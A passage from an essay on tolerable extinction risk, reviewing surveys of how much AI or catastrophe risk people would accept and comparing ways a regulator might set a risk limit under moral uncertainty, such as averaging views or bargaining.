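The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind homelessness and law and order.

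### What risk people say they would accept

Most surveys ask how likely extinction is or how urgently governments should act, not how much risk is acceptable. For example, Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while participants' median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. Someone can want a risk reduced long before it becomes the top priority, so these thresholds are not tolerability limits. But they are far higher than the facility's risk, which adds up to 1 in 100,000 over a century.

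A follow-up experiment with 1,000 Americans tested whether people would lower the threshold if they thought about scale. Half the participants first set a threshold for a risk to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. Yet the two groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues. In a separate study, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences had no detectable effect on either the threshold or the priority. Limits such as Kent's depend on that multiplication, but people don't seem to do it unprompted or to change their priorities much after learning it.

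A survey of 933 Australians comes closest to asking about acceptable risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in return for solving climate change and 20 extra years of life. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the break-even risk for 20 extra years would be 33%, as in Bostrom's model, so half the sample refused a risk less than one-thirtieth of the break-even level. This gives some support to Häggström's guess that an average person would find such an offer outrageous, although he imagined a reward of living to 1,000. The other half apparently did not rule out a 1% risk. Even spread over a century, that is 10,000 times Russell's looser limit.

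Noetel also reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe is extinction, the ten-year delay saves about 370 million expected lives. At today's rates, about 620 million people would die of other causes in those ten years. Someone who expected AI to prevent most of those deaths and counted only the living should oppose the delay. Supporters may doubt the medical benefits, not have thought of them, or care about something besides the number of deaths.

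We should be cautious about all these answers, because the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) does not define "catastrophic" or give the wording of the survey's questions (the technical report is dated November 2025). If respondents pictured a disaster that killed thousands, we can't infer from their refusals what they think about extinction. People who follow the subject closely can disagree about such words too. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports an online poll in which about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count permanent disempowerment as "doom".

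The same survey found that 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. The hypothetical facility exposes each person to the same risk as three flights a year. Many people would accept that risk for themselves, but such a limit covers only individual risk.

### Setting a limit without choosing a view

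A regulator who can't decide between the premises may still have to license the facility or refuse it. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that only individual risk matters, with a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year. The regulator also sees a 40% chance that the limit should be one expected death a year among the living, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and a 10% chance that 10¹⁶ future lives count too, which lowers the limit to 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

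| Method | Resulting yearly limit | The facility |
|---|---|---|
| Take the strictest view | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁹ times too high |
| Average the losses | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁸ times too high |
| Average the exponents of the limits | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 37 times too high |
| Average the limits | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | passes |

Taking the strictest view is simple, and it makes sense if setting the limit too loose is a much worse mistake than setting it too strict. But the strictest view would determine the limit even if the regulator gave it a one in a billion chance of being right. Adding Bostrom's figure for lives in space would lower the limit to 10⁻³², and adding maximin would lower it to zero. Like maximin, the method also ignores what living people would lose from a refusal.

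Averaging uses the regulator's degrees of confidence, but the answer depends on what we average. The average of the three limits is almost exactly half of 10⁻⁶, because the other two are too small to affect it. If we average the losses instead, the largest loss determines the result, since a 10% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is an expected loss of 10¹⁵, far more than everyone now alive. The two methods give limits that differ by a factor of 500 million, although the regulator's beliefs are the same in both.

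Averaging the exponents gives each view influence in proportion to its probability. The exponents here are −6, about −9.9 and −16, and their weighted average is about −8.6, which falls within Russell's range by coincidence. Nobody has given a strong reason for averaging orders of magnitude, and a single view with a limit of zero would still force the result to zero.

A deeper problem with averaging losses is that the views may not measure loss in the same unit. People who disagree about whether an unborn life counts as a loss disagree about more than the size of the loss, and neither theory provides a way to convert its losses into the other's. If we instead assume that extinction is equally important on every view, the 10¹⁶ lives no longer dominate the average, but we also discard the claim that those lives make extinction far more important.

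Taking the weights from a survey would not help much. Suppose a regulator split its confidence between the limit for living people and the limit for 10¹⁶ future lives, and weighted the second by the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. That share was 23% without a prompt and 77% after participants read a description of an excellent future. Moving from 23% to 77% tightens the limit about 3 times if the regulator averages losses, and about 2,000 times if it averages exponents.

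Under bargaining, the regulator imagines that each view has a representative whose influence is proportional to the view's probability, and that the representatives can trade across many decisions. Suppose they share control of a $300 billion yearly budget for health and safety. The representative of future generations, with 10%, controls $30 billion. The other two would lose $20 billion a year of benefits if the facility closed, so this representative could compensate them in full. The representative could not afford to stop an activity worth $1 trillion a year, but could pay for safeguards. The limit would therefore depend on the activity's benefits and the regulator's confidence in each view, but not on whether the estimate of future lives is 10¹⁶ or 10⁵².

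The outcome, however, depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. If the facility runs by default, those representing future generations have to make concessions to close it, and if it stays closed by default, the others have to make concessions to open it. The regulator chooses the default, and so decides part of the dispute before the bargaining starts. An official with only one licence to grant would also have nothing to trade.
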